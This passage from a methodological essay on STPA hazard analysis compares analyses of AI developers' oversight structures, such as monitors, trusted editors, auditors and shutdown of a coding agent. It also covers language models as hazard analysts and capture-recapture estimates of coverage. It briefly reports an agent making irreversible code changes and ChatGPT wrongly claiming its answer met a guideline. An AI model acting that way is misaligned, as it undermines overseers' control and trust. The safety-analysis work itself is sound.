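| Replace suspicious work | A trusted editing model | The oversight box |
| Stop the agent | The team that maintains the safeguards shuts down the deployment | The oversight box or the engineer stops one instance |
| Test the monitors | A periodic evaluator | No separate controller |

Mylius's model lets an analyst describe a hand-over that goes wrong between parts of the oversight system. One of his UCAs is that the routing software asks the human auditor to check a suspicious piece of work only after it has run. He models the software and the auditor separately, so the request between them has its own row in the table. Carlucci and colleagues put both in one box, so they have no such row, as when an analyst draws the two pilots as one flight crew.

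They can still find part of the problem in the fourth step, where their causes of a late intervention include a signal that is stuck somewhere on its way to the controller. But this explains only why the oversight as a whole acted late. Their model doesn't identify the part that should have acted sooner, and it doesn't represent the fact that one of Mylius's monitors is a copy of the agent and may share its faults.

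One of Carlucci and colleagues' loss scenarios describes a problem between two controllers that does not appear in Mylius's printed examples. Their engineer and their oversight team can both stop the agent, so each may wait for the other to do it. In Mylius's examples, only one team has the command to shut down the deployment. However, he prints the UCAs for only four control actions, so his full analysis may contain a similar case.

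A larger difference comes from the choice of losses. Suppose the agent makes irreversible changes to the company's code, but no code leaves the company. Carlucci and colleagues treat this as a central case, as a loss of human control, and their hazards include a deployment that people cannot safely roll back or shut down. Mylius's loss of operational capacity might cover it, but he develops loss scenarios only for the loss of intellectual property. An analyst who continued from those scenarios would have no reason to examine the irreversible changes.

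The analyses each find that the overseers may stop the agent too late. Mylius traces the delay to commercial pressure and a security team without the authority to insist. Carlucci and colleagues trace it to several causes, including slow decision procedures and the engineer's conflicting incentives. Whether the analyses agree here depends on whether stopping one instance is the same action as shutting down the whole deployment. The two can differ in effect, because stopping one instance does not help if the others have the same fault.

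Carlucci and colleagues drew a second model of the same developer, which differs from their first about as much as Mylius's does. It was made for STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a related method in which analysts take a written description of how an organisation should work and look for missing controllers and feedback. The second model has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships. It replaces the single oversight box with several controllers, including a first-stage monitor, a second-stage filter, a small human audit team, an offline monitor and an incident response team. Even if all three controllers from the STPA model had counterparts among the 15, any-two agreement could be at most 3/15, or 20%.

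Using the finer model, Carlucci and colleagues found a named officer in the public documents who may approve a temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict one. The coarse STPA model could not have produced this finding because it has no controller that approves deployments.

This does not test intra-analyst reliability, since the two models serve different methods and Carlucci and colleagues chose the coarser one to keep the analysis manageable. But all three models have the developer as their boundary, and they have from three to 15 controllers. Agreeing on a boundary therefore does little to make control structures similar unless the analysts also agree on the level of detail.

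### Why the differences do not measure variability

Mylius's analysis and that of Carlucci and colleagues addressed different questions from different source material, so the gap between them is not a measure of inter-analyst variability. Mylius asked how a model might get code out of a company, working from a single sketch that already specified the monitors and the auditor. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical developer from many public documents to ask how a company might lose control of its agent. Two equally careful analysts with the same habits would have produced different STPA models from these starting points.

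The analyses are also not independent. Carlucci and colleagues cite Mylius and thank him for his comments, and Barrett and colleagues thank him for sharing his experience with STPA. Fillingham is an author of both papers on loss of control. Familiarity with earlier work could have made the later analyses more similar, because people reuse losses and terms they have seen. It could also have made them less similar. Carlucci and colleagues, citing Mylius, note that previous work concentrated on the loss of intellectual property, and they give most of their attention to the loss of human control.

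The published tables are incomplete too. Mylius shows four of his 18 hazards and UCAs for four of his control actions, so a score based on the printed tables would count as missing many items he may well have found. Carlucci and colleagues had one instance of a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios and another group them into roughly 30 general types. Their scenarios are much broader than the four Mylius describes in detail, so a researcher matching the two lists would have to decide whether "procedural delay" covers any delay with an organisational cause.

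The comparison still shows that analysts can draw very different control structures for an AI developer without breaking any rule of STPA, but it does not show how often two teams with the same question and documents would differ this much.

### Whether AI makes results vary more

Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would produce different control structures and sets of hazards. They attribute this to the choices analysts make, including the losses, the boundary, what counts as a controller and how to group loss scenarios. They consider this variation a standard property of qualitative safety methods, not a flaw in their own application. They say that such methods make judgements open to inspection without eliminating them, and they offer their results as "one defensible application of each method".

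This is unusually candid for a published STPA, but it is an expectation that they didn't test. It also leaves open whether AI makes the problem worse, because every STPA could have some variability and there could still be more of it for some kinds of system than for others.

One reason to expect analysts to differ more on AI systems is that the boundary of an AI system is unclear. An analyst could draw it around the trained model, the product that contains the model, the company, or the company and its customers. Part of this difficulty doesn't arise in the two analyses of developers, because the agent's user is an employee. For a chatbot that anyone can use, the analyst would have to decide whether the users are inside the boundary.

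The boundary also affects whose losses count. A team that put the public first would start with different losses from those in the two analyses. None of the 12 losses they list is a death or an injury, although these are usually the first losses an STPA team writes down. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include other stakeholders' losses, such as losses to national security. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately assign harm to society to a higher level, arguing that mixing the levels would blur the boundary.

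However, unclear boundaries are also common outside AI. The earlier cases of the train doors and the warfarin service had the same problem. Large organisations in any industry have contractors, regulators and customers whom an analyst may include or leave out. AI seems to add to the analyst's options for where to draw the boundary.

Analysts can also disagree about the role of the AI. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process, but in the loop they analyse it is only part of the controlled process. Carlucci and colleagues give the agent both roles in their STPA. The engineer controls the agent, which controls the codebase by writing code and running commands. Six of their 22 UCAs belong to the agent. In their STECA model the coding agent is only a controlled process, so an STPA built on that model would have no rows for those six.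 Its analysts might still find some of them in the fourth step, as cases where the controlled process doesn't respond as it should.

STPA can already represent a component that is controlled and also controls something else. A pilot follows instructions from air traffic control and controls the aircraft, and the engineer in Carlucci and colleagues' model is also in the middle of a hierarchy. But analysts have decades of practice in treating pilots as controllers, while published analyses of AI do not yet share a convention.

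Another reason is that AI companies keep much of their organisation private. Carlucci and colleagues could not tell from the public record who maintains the agent's access policy, who assesses catastrophic risk, who may pause or restrict a model, or who reports incidents to the regulator. They recorded these controllers as absent. Another team could just as reasonably have assigned the power to pause a model to the head of safety or to the board, and each choice would produce different UCAs and arrows in the control structure.

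Carlucci and colleagues found the lack of information less of an obstacle than they had feared, because public documents were enough to build a plausible control structure. Those documents may still not be enough for two teams to arrive at the same structure, but this problem comes from working outside the company. An internal team could ask who has the authority to pause a model, while outsiders would have to guess, as they would if they analysed a secretive chemical company.

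The reason most specific to AI is that no specification fixes how a trained model behaves. Two analysts who disagree about what the train door controller will do can look up its finite set of rules, but no document can settle a disagreement about what a language model is likely to do. *RL-STPA* (2026) says that the steps of STPA map clearly onto the engineered parts of traditional systems, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns its behaviour through trial and error. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent partly because the wide scope of general-purpose agents makes it hard to state precise safety requirements for them.

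Carlucci and colleagues, however, report that they could apply STPA's default procedure and that their methods needed little adaptation. The exception was FRAM, a third method they used, because it assumes that technology behaves consistently and they had to override that assumption for the agent. Their experience is good evidence that a team can carry out an STPA of an AI agent without changing the method, but two teams could both do so and still disagree. A better counterargument is that people have no specification either, and STPA analysts have long included them as controllers. Barrett and colleagues also make this comparison, but note that AI may differ from people in speed and in the scale of possible deception.

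Finally, AI systems change often. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a model upgrade can change the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitors still suit the previous model. Two analyses made six months apart may differ because the system changed. Frequent change makes an STPA go out of date faster, but it doesn't make analysts disagree if they work from documents of the same date. Non-AI designs can also change during an analysis, as in the earlier project on convoy driving.

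These arguments make it likely that outside analysts currently agree less when analysing an AI developer than when analysing a train door. Most of the extra disagreement would probably come from private information and the lack of shared conventions, which would affect any new and secretive industry. If so, the disagreement should shrink as companies disclose more and analysts learn from one another. Unspecified behaviour would still cause some disagreement, probably most often in the fourth step, where analysts have to say why a controller might act unsafely.

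### Evidence from language models as analysts

No published study appears to have given several human teams an AI system and a conventional one to analyse under equal conditions. The nearest thing is the work of Tetteh and colleagues, whose analysts were language models. They ran the same procedure on their own software and on three conventional systems: automatic emergency braking, a drug infusion pump and an automatic landing system for a drone. Two of the models analysed all four systems three times each, with these average numbers of UCAs:

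| System | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 152 | 112 | 1.4 |
| Infusion pump | 207 | 120 | 1.7 |
| Drone landing | 212 | 72 | 2.9 |
| AI-based STPA software | 253 | 128 | 2.0 |

The gap between the two models on the AI system is within the range for the three conventional systems, and so is the variation between repeat runs. Gemini produced the same number of UCAs in every run on all four systems. Claude's count varied by about 7% on the AI system and by 3% to 7% on the others.

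The figures are counts, though, not measures of agreement. Each system's description also listed possible control actions, which removed some of the freedom that might make AI systems harder to agree on.

Even so, the models' control structures differed greatly. The software creates four entries for every control action, one for each type of UCA. In a single run on the AI system, four models produced between 48 and 248 entries, so their control structures had between 12 and 62 control actions. The tables differed in length only because of the second step of STPA, modelling the control structure.

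### A test under equal conditions

A proper test would need several human teams to analyse one AI system and one conventional system. Teams analysing the same system would all use the same documents, but some would choose their own boundary and others would receive a fixed one.

The two systems should be as alike as possible. One could be a software company with an AI coding agent, and the other the same company with a conventional program that updates code by fixed rules. The engineers, reviewers and codebase would be the same in both, so a difference in agreement would probably come from the agent. If the researchers compared an AI developer with a train door, they would also be comparing a large organisation with a small device.

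The documents should be of similar length for both systems. When Tetteh and colleagues described the same software in 66, 227 and 490 words without adding any components, their tool produced 60, 48 and 80 UCAs, respectively. The documents should also name the people with authority over the agent or the program. Otherwise the test would partly measure the effect of missing information. Researchers could study that effect separately by withholding the names from some teams.

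Each team should analyse only one system, because a team that analysed both would reuse the first control structure for the second. With six teams in each of the four groups, the test would need 24 teams and would yield 15 pairs of teams per group. Nobody on a team should have read the published analyses. In the groups with a fixed boundary, the organisers would say what is inside the system but let the teams choose the controllers. The people who match the results should not know whether a team was given a boundary.

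Suppose the average any-two agreement on UCAs came out like this:

| System | Teams choose the boundary | Fixed boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 40% | 50% |
| AI agent | 20% | 45% |

In these invented results, AI lowers agreement by 20 percentage points when teams choose the boundary but by only five when it is fixed. The choice of boundary would then account for about three quarters of the extra variability, so a standard boundary would be worthwhile. If agreement on the AI agent with a fixed boundary were 30% instead, AI would still lower agreement by 20 points, and something other than the boundary would have to be the cause. Separate scores for controllers, UCAs and loss scenarios would help to identify that cause. Teams that agreed on the controllers but not on the loss scenarios would probably disagree about how the agent behaves rather than how the company works.

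One unusual team would affect five of the 15 pairs of teams in its group, so only a large gap would be convincing. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with other pairs of systems before applying the result to AI in general, because teams may agree more or less about a coding agent than about a chatbot or a self-driving car.

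## Procedures and software meant to make STPA repeatable

Developers and users of STPA have tried to make its results depend less on the analyst, mostly by giving everyone the same forms to fill in. These forms leave less room for disagreement about how to word an unsafe control action (UCA), which contexts to consider and where to look for causes. But most of them apply only after someone has drawn the control structure. There also seems to be no published trial comparing agreement among teams that used one of these aids with agreement among teams that did not.

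### A fixed form for unsafe control actions

The standard form of a UCA has four parts: a controller, a type, a control action and a context. In an example from Thomas (2024), *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, a computer gives the command to shift into park while the vehicle is moving. The computer is the controller, "gives" is the type, shifting into park is the control action, and the moving vehicle is the context. The analyst also notes which hazard the UCA leads to.

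The form mainly constrains wording. An analyst with a vague worry about the gearbox has to work out which controller does what, and when, before writing it as a UCA. But it doesn't help analysts think of UCAs, and two people can use it correctly and write about entirely different contexts.

An analyst or a language model can also fill in the form without adding any information. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, had the language model GPT-4o write UCAs for the aircraft brakes in the STPA handbook. In one, the brake unit does not engage automatic braking "when required", a phrase that fills the slot for the context without describing one. The model also linked this UCA to aircraft flying too close together, although automatic brakes work on the ground.

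### Working through the contexts

Thomas's 2012 method of enumerating contexts goes further, because it generates candidate UCAs for the analyst to judge. It has five steps:

1. Take the variables that the hazards mention, such as whether the train is moving.
2. List the possible values of each variable.
3. Combine the values into contexts.
4. Pair every context with every control action, once for giving the command and once for not giving it.
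5. Decide which combinations are hazardous and delete the rest. Where the command is given, also check whether giving it too early or too late would be hazardous, even if giving it on time is safe.

The earlier example dealt with giving the command to open the train doors. For not giving it, Thomas uses four variables with two values each, which makes 16 contexts. He merges them into five rows:

| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Hazardous not to open the doors? |
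|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No | At platform | Clear | No |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Person in it | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Not at platform | Either | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | Yes |
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | No |

With this method, two analysts who start with the same variables and values will both consider all 16 contexts. They can still disagree about the last column, and merging rows can hide the disagreement.

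The bottom row covers eight contexts, and in four of them the train is moving with a person in the doorway. Thomas marks all eight as not hazardous, presumably because opening the doors of a moving train is dangerous too. But the person is still in danger, and the remedy is to stop the train, which the door controller can't do. An analyst who kept these contexts separate might have asked who can stop the train. Thomas recommends looking beyond the door controller when a combination of conditions exposes a conflict like this.

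He describes the last step as a "trimming exercise", because the generated list includes every real UCA and the team only has to delete the others. But the list includes every real UCA only if the team starts with the right hazards, controllers, control actions, variables and values. Suppose analysts A and B from the earlier example both use these four variables. A has two control actions, so her list has 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 candidates. B has five, so his has 160. The 96 extra candidates involve the driver or the dispatcher, and A can't find them by trimming her list because they were never on it.

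### Four places to look for causes

According to Thomas's 2024 slides, users liked the structure of the UCA step but found the search for loss scenarios ad hoc. He therefore sorts scenarios into four classes according to where control goes wrong. The analyst gets one broad scenario per class by substituting the parts of the UCA into a template. For the Mars Polar Lander, the UCA is that the thruster controller shuts down the engines while the lander is in the air:

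| Class | Scenario for the lander |
|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the controller gives the shutdown command anyway. |
| Unsafe feedback | The lander is in the air, but the touchdown input doesn't show this. |
| Unsafe control path | The controller doesn't give the command in the air, but the lander receives it. |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The engines receive no command in the air but shut down anyway. |

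The analyst first looks for design changes that would prevent each broad scenario, then asks what could cause the scenario, both with and without a component failure. Thomas's analysis of unsafe controller behaviour leads to the requirement that the software must not shut down the engines without an active landing signal. He says the real software lacked this requirement.

The real crash falls under unsafe feedback. Thomas assumes that the touchdown sensor works as specified and reasons backward from its output. If the output is "touchdown", the input must be vibration above a set threshold. The analyst can then ask the engineers what could shake the footpads that much in the air. Two possible answers are the legs unfolding and the parachute opening.

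This is a much better question than "what else could go wrong?", and it makes the search depend less on imagination. Someone still has to know that unfolding the legs shakes the footpads. Thomas also knew the cause of the crash when he wrote the example, so we can't tell from it how often a team without that knowledge would find the cause.

The classes limit where analysts look and, to some extent, when they stop. For example, under unsafe controller behaviour, analysts stop at the controller's boundary, and they deal with the source of a wrong input under unsafe feedback. But Thomas offers two ways to go into detail. A team can ask specialists for causes, which took less than 15 minutes in a real project, or work through a general model of a controller's responsibilities, beliefs, decisions and inputs. Two teams could choose different options and end up with very different lists of causes.

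Thomas reports that the new process improves repeatability and makes results less dependent on who does the analysis. He lists 14 applications from 2016 to 2024, in fields including aviation, cars, space and nuclear power, and says that all of them uncovered critical scenarios that people had overlooked. Thomas is an author of at least four of the 14, and six are MIT theses. The list is evidence that the process helps people find scenarios, although some of the benefit may come from analysing a system again. Thomas gives no agreement scores and describes no comparison of separate teams, so the list does not support his claim about repeatability.

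Part of the claim is true by design, because two teams that start with the same UCA will get the same four broad scenarios by filling in the same template. They would agree completely on these before thinking about the system, so a fair test would compare the detailed causes, such as the unfolding legs.

### What constrains the drawing

All these forms start from an existing control structure. The main aid for the earlier step of building that structure is a reference control structure, a general diagram for one family of systems. Analysts adapt the diagram to their own case.

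Diemert and Weber built one for self-adaptive systems, which have a managed part that does the work and a managing part that reconfigures it. They give seven steps for drawing such a system:

1. Draw the managing system and the managed system.
2. Divide the managed system into processes and, where needed, controllers, sensors and actuators.
3. Add outside inputs and disturbances.
4. Add the probes that take measurements for the managing system and the effectors that carry out its changes.
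5. Divide the managing system into components that monitor, analyse, plan and execute.
6. Add the store of knowledge that these components share.
7. Add any higher-level controllers that influence the managing system, for example by changing its goals.

Two teams that follow these steps will probably agree on most of the managing system, because the reference structure supplies its parts. They may differ more on outside inputs, which are necessary only if the team considers them relevant, and on higher-level controllers, which are optional. A team would usually add a human operator or a manager to the diagram in these steps, so it could leave out both and still have followed the procedure.

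Diemert and Weber also list the minimum that analysts must consider for each type of adaptation. For instance, if some configurations are safe only under certain conditions, analysts must consider that the system may apply one when those conditions don't hold. Analysts must first classify the adaptation, which is another judgement. They also have to decide how many loss scenarios to write. Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two for each UCA because there were so many possible combinations.

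They applied the method to a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, and found 8, 29 and 45 UCAs respectively. They believe the drawing steps make results more repeatable, because the steps organised their thinking and they often returned to the source documents to confirm details. They base this on their own impression of steps they designed, not on a repeatability study. They suggest a trial in which one group would use ordinary STPA and another their version, but they propose measuring only the number of UCAs and scenarios, the complexity of the diagrams and the effort. To learn whether the reference structure improves agreement, researchers would also have to compare the lists within each group.

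A similar reference structure for AI developers could give analysts some of the shared conventions they lack when studying these companies. It would have to specify who is in charge, because if managers were optional, each team of analysts would decide for itself who can pause a model.

### Facilitators and review

A facilitator can influence how a team draws its diagram in any industry, because the team can ask for help before it has one. Thomas recommends that practitioners with basic training do most of the work, with an STPA expert as facilitator to guide them on the method and specialists to answer questions about the system. The facilitator can help them decide, for example, what counts as a controller and how much detail to include.

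The evidence that facilitators make STPA more repeatable is weak. Every workshop group at the NRC could consult an expert, while the team in the audited information-system project had no experienced facilitator. Neither case included comparable teams with and without a facilitator. If the same facilitator guides two teams, some of their agreement may come from that person's habits. Two facilitators could disagree about the boundary just as two analysts can.

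Reviewers can easily check whether a team has filled in the forms. Software by Tetteh and colleagues automates some of this with eight checks for problems such as vague wording and missing links between items. In one analysis, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots for UCAs, and every UCA had a hazard and a safety constraint attached. Tetteh and colleagues note that their software's design guarantees most of this result. The model marked no slots as "not applicable". This is suspicious because a command without a duration cannot stop too soon or last too long.

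This kind of check cannot reveal a missing controller, because the software creates slots only for the controllers in the diagram. A reviewer would have a better chance of finding one by drawing their own control structure before looking at the team's. This takes far less work than a second STPA, and it tests the control structure, which the rest of the analysis depends on.

### Language models as analysts

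Language models could make STPA more repeatable if everyone used the same one. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 position paper on software that contains machine learning, predicts that using language models under human oversight will reduce the dependence on highly experienced safety experts. Results may then depend on the choice of model instead.

Early attempts to use large language models for STPA worked poorly. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two analysts with experience of STPA judged a model's answers about a simple water heater. Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise the results as less than half correct, and those of a later ChatGPT study as about half correct. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides, describes a failed attempt to get ChatGPT to write hazards for a satellite in the handbook's form. When the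 user insisted on the form, ChatGPT produced the failure of an onboard processing unit, which is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard, along with a statement that the answer followed the guideline.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues report much better results. They gave GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure for the aircraft brakes, and asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the UCAs and 49 of the scenarios as correct and useful. However, people had already made the choices in STPA's first two steps, and the researchers did not run the model again to see whether it would produce the same lists.

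The ratings may also be too generous. The prompt included the handbook's example hazards for other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. In one of them, a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators rated all 22 as correct and useful, although they don't help an engineer analyse aircraft brakes.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues did compare the model with human experts on a smaller task, linking hazards to losses in five examples from the handbook. The model found every link in the handbook and added others. In the radiation therapy example, their scores imply that the model made eight links and the handbook four, an any-two agreement of 50%. They found that some of the extra links were correct. For example, the handbook does not link unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient.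 This is more evidence that an expert reference can be incomplete.

### Variation between runs, models and instructions

Tetteh and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how much language models vary. Five models analysed the emergency braking, infusion pump and drone landing systems, and four of them did so three times. The researchers counted the UCAs and used keywords to check which of 29 themes came up in each run. They calculated a kappa for whether the same themes came up every time, with 1 meaning perfect agreement:

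| Model | Mean UCAs per system, first run | Variation in UCA count between runs | Kappa for themes between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 3–7% | 0.62–0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 0% | 0.95–1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91 | 2–24% | 0.48–0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 6–12% | 0.70–0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | Not repeated | Not repeated |

In the terms used for human analysts, the models were fairly consistent with themselves but differed greatly from one another, at least in the number of UCAs they listed. The most thorough model wrote about four times as many as the least thorough one, while the count from a given model usually varied by less than 12% between runs.

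Runs that produce a similar number of UCAs can still differ in content. On emergency braking, the number of UCAs from Claude Sonnet 4 varied by less than 3%, but its kappa for themes was only 0.62. Kappa is a crude measure here because two runs can mention the same theme but identify different hazards. Tetteh and colleagues do not report how many individual UCAs reappeared from one run to the next.

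They also tested whether stricter instructions made results more consistent. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini analysed the STPA software itself three times under each set of instructions. Without added rules, the number of UCAs varied by 18% between runs. With the full set of rules, it varied by 2%, but the kappa for themes fell from 0.75 to 0.54. With only three runs each, the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the rules made the content more consistent.

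Models' results can also differ when their tables are the same size. In single runs on that system, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both had 48 slots for UCAs, but GPT-4o wrote 38 safety constraints and GPT-4o-mini wrote 25. The software requests a constraint for each slot the model classifies as applicable, so GPT-4o apparently ruled out 10 slots and GPT-4o-mini 23. The fixed form made both models cover all four types of UCA for each control action, but they still differed on which ones applied.

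The models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may be more accurate, but they would still need to be compared with people. Tetteh and colleagues say their software's analyses have not yet been scored by safety engineers. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report the any-two agreement between complete STPAs by language models and by independent human teams.

### When a shared aid causes shared omissions

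An aid can make analysts agree more without making their results more valid. Suppose a system has 40 hazards, and two analysts working without an aid each find 20, of which 10 are the same. Together they have found 30 hazards, so their any-two agreement is 10/30, or 33%. If they then use a checklist that covers 24 of the 40 hazards, and both find exactly those 24, their agreement rises to 100%. Each analyst has found four more hazards than before, but together they have found six fewer, and both miss the 16 that the checklist omits.

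In practice, analysts would probably add some hazards of their own, so the loss would be smaller. But the effect is likely whenever an aid replaces independent thought. In his 2012 report, Thomas cites a similar criticism of expert estimates in fault trees, which is that methods of reducing bias may make experts agree more without showing that their estimates are right.

A shared language model can have the same effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most repeatable model in the table, so most of its omissions would probably recur from run to run. If two teams asked it for UCAs and reviewed the same list, part of their agreement would come from the model. The single model that wrote the loss scenarios for Carlucci and colleagues could have influenced a second team in the same way.

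Using several models helps only if their omissions differ. Tetteh and colleagues show the losses that four models listed for a patient-controlled infusion pump, and interpret the overlap as a sign of substantive agreement. All four lists include overdoses and breaches of regulations, but they also all omit theft of the drug. These pumps often deliver opioids, so a hospital might well count theft as a loss. The models may share this gap because they were trained on much of the same public text.

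When analysts miss the same things, estimates of coverage that assume they work independently are too high. Teams can keep some independence by delaying the use of shared aids. Two people could each draw a control structure from the system's documents, then compare their drawings and settle the differences before anyone opens a reference structure or consults a language model. The team can fill in the forms for unsafe control actions, contexts and scenarios after it has discussed which controllers, such as a dispatcher, belong in the diagram.

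## What variability implies for a claim of coverage

A developer who offers an STPA as evidence of safety will usually want to say how much the analysis covered. This could mean any of the following:

- The cell claim: the analysts examined every cell of their table.
- The model claim: they found every unsafe control action (UCA) in the control structure they drew.
- The system claim: they found every hazard of the system.

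A reviewer can check the cell claim by looking for blanks. The model claim is harder to check, because a cell that should have three entries looks complete with only one. The system claim is harder still, because its truth depends on the real system, which may include things the analysts did not model.

Suppose analysts A and B from the train door example each fill in every cell and find every UCA their models contain. The cell claim and the model claim are then true for both. But if A also makes the system claim, B can refute it by pointing to the dispatcher, and a third analyst can refute B's system claim by pointing to the control centre. Whenever two teams find different hazards in the same system and each says its list is complete, at least one is wrong.

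The same could happen with the two published analyses of AI developers, since only Mylius's model has a row for the routing software's requests to the human auditor. Each table could be complete for its own model, and a reader would still not know whether either analysis had found every way the company could lose control of its agent.

### What the completeness arguments establish

Leveson and Thomas write that the four types of UCA are "provably complete". They don't include a proof, but one is easy to reconstruct. In any context, a controller either gives a command or doesn't. If giving it is dangerous, the danger comes from the command itself (including its size or direction), when it starts, or how long it lasts. Every UCA therefore belongs to one of the four types.

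This proves that the table has enough columns, but not that the analyst has found everything that belongs in them. Similarly, every animal is either a vertebrate or an invertebrate, but sorting a forest's animals under those two headings doesn't ensure that the list is complete.

Thomas's 2012 method of enumerating contexts better supports the model claim, since its list includes every UCA that the team's inputs allow. But the method builds contexts only from variables that appear in the hazards. For train doors, the hazard is that they open away from a platform, which leaves out the side of the train they are on. The resulting table marks opening the doors at a platform as not hazardous, although a passenger could fall onto the track if the doors on the far side opened.

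Until somebody thinks to add the side of the train as a variable, the gap in the hazards leaves a matching gap in the contexts. It is therefore circular to argue that the list of hazards is complete because the list of UCAs is complete, since the analysts used the hazards to generate the UCAs. Thomas's four classes of loss scenario have a similar limit, because they only classify where control can go wrong in a diagram that someone has already drawn.

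Leveson and Thomas also write that STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, omits no causes. This seems to mean that the model can represent any cause, though a particular team could still overlook many of them. They claim much less for the search itself, calling their own guide to finding loss scenarios "almost surely incomplete" and warning analysts not to use it as a checklist.

They also say that a control structure doesn't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. If the cables of two controllers run through the same duct, one fire could cut both, but the diagram shows only two separate arrows. An analyst may think of the shared duct in the fourth step, but nothing in the diagram indicates it.

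Older methods offer no better guarantee of coverage. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They say that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness and argue that only a system approach can provide it. A system approach such as STPA allows for more kinds of cause, but someone still has to decide which people and organisations belong to the system.

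The completeness arguments therefore support the model claim at most, and only if the analysts' inputs and judgements are right.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Two separate analyses of the same system provide some evidence about how many hazards neither team found. Biologists have a similar problem in estimating how many fish are in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If a third of the second catch is marked, they infer that the first catch was about a third of all the fish.

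For hazard analysis, one team's list is the first catch and the other team's list is the second. With n₁ items on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In the earlier example, the two teams listed 20 and 30 UCAs, with 10 in common, so the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 10 = 60. Together they found 40 distinct UCAs, about 67% of that estimate.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the formula in a way that shows where the missing items come from. The items fall into four groups:

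| | B found | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A found | 10 | 10 |
| A missed | 20 | unknown |

B found half of the items that A found. If the two worked independently, B should also have found half of the items that A missed. B found 20 of those, so there should be another 20 that both missed.

An estimate from such short lists is very uncertain. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a total of 58. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from the 40 already found to about 77, so the two teams may have found anywhere from about half of the total to all of it.

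The result also depends on how the researcher matches the items. In the earlier example, the teams have 16 items in common under a looser matching rule, instead of 10. The estimated total falls to 37.5, of which the teams have found 34, so their apparent coverage rises from 67% to 91% even though they have found no new hazards.

### When the estimate is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the system stays the same while both teams analyse it, that the teams work independently, and that every item is equally easy to find. The last assumption is almost certainly false for hazards. Suppose a system has 60 hazards, 20 obvious and 40 subtle. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any given obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any given subtle one. On average, each team lists 22 hazards, and 16.6 are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimated total of 29.2. Between them, the teams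 have found 27.4 hazards, which is 94% of the estimated total but only 46% of the actual 60.

Shared training, documents, facilitators and software have the same effect, because they lead both teams to the same items. In the earlier checklist example, two analysts found the same 24 of 40 hazards. The formula would give a total of 24 × 24 / 24 = 24 and a coverage of 100%, although the true coverage is 60%.

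A narrow boundary can also make coverage look perfect. Suppose A and B each write one UCA per cell in the train door example. A has 8 and B has 20, including all of A's. The estimated total is 8 × 20 / 8 = 20, so B appears to have found every UCA. But B's model leaves out the control centre and the people who maintain the door sensors. Neither analyst could have listed a UCA for them, so the estimate leaves those UCAs out.

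The estimate can also be too pessimistic. If one team concentrates on software and the other on staff procedures, they will have few items in common even if both are thorough. Differences in level of detail also reduce the number of matches. But most of the likely errors in STPA make coverage look better than it is, because analysts tend to have learned the method from the same few sources and because some hazards are much harder to see than others.

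### The record of capture-recapture

Outside biology, most experience with capture-recapture comes from software inspection, in which several people look for defects in the same document or program. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced it there in 1992. It is meant to help a team decide whether to inspect a document again. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review that found inspections catch only 57% of defects on average.

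*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of capture-recapture on data from real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the underestimates could be substantial. The paper recommends a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

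El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using two inspectors, but their test was easier. They simulated inspections to see whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's version did better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. An estimate can be good enough for that decision but far too rough for stating what share of the defects a team has found.

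*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also reports underestimates and proposes a correction based on experience, which improved the results in an experiment. Safety engineers would struggle to make the same correction for STPA because they would need past systems whose hazards are all known. Software inspectors also read the same document, whereas each STPA team draws its own model. Capture-recapture will therefore probably be less accurate for STPA than for software inspections.

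Caseley and colleagues applied the simple formula to the two defence companies' hazard logs, both halfway and at the end:

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in each log | 45 and 33 | 40 and 41 |
| Hazards in both logs | 22 | 35 |
| Distinct hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
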